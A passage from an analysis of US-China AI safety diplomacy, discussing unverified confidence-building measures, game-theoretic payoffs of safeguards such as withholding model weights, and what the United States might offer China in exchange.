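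The current arrangements are much closer to the modest version. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) because they include no enforcement or verification. That makes them easy to start, but neither side can do much if the other gives a good presentation and then changes nothing.

How much this matters depends on how much a developer or country gives up by adopting the safeguard. A developer loses so little by leaving virology out of the training data that a good explanation might be enough to persuade it, and outsiders can test the result. In the assurance game, such evidence can persuade the other country to guard its models too, without a bargain. But if withholding a model's weights lowers China's payoff by 9, as in the earlier example, China will not withhold them unless it gets something in return, however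 much it learns about American testing.

The most natural offer would be to let Chinese banks and security teams use the best American models for defence, which would partly make up for what they lost. Paul Triolo, an analyst who follows Chinese technology, calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree that it should stay off the agenda. So for now, the United States has little to offer in exchange for the safeguard that would matter most.
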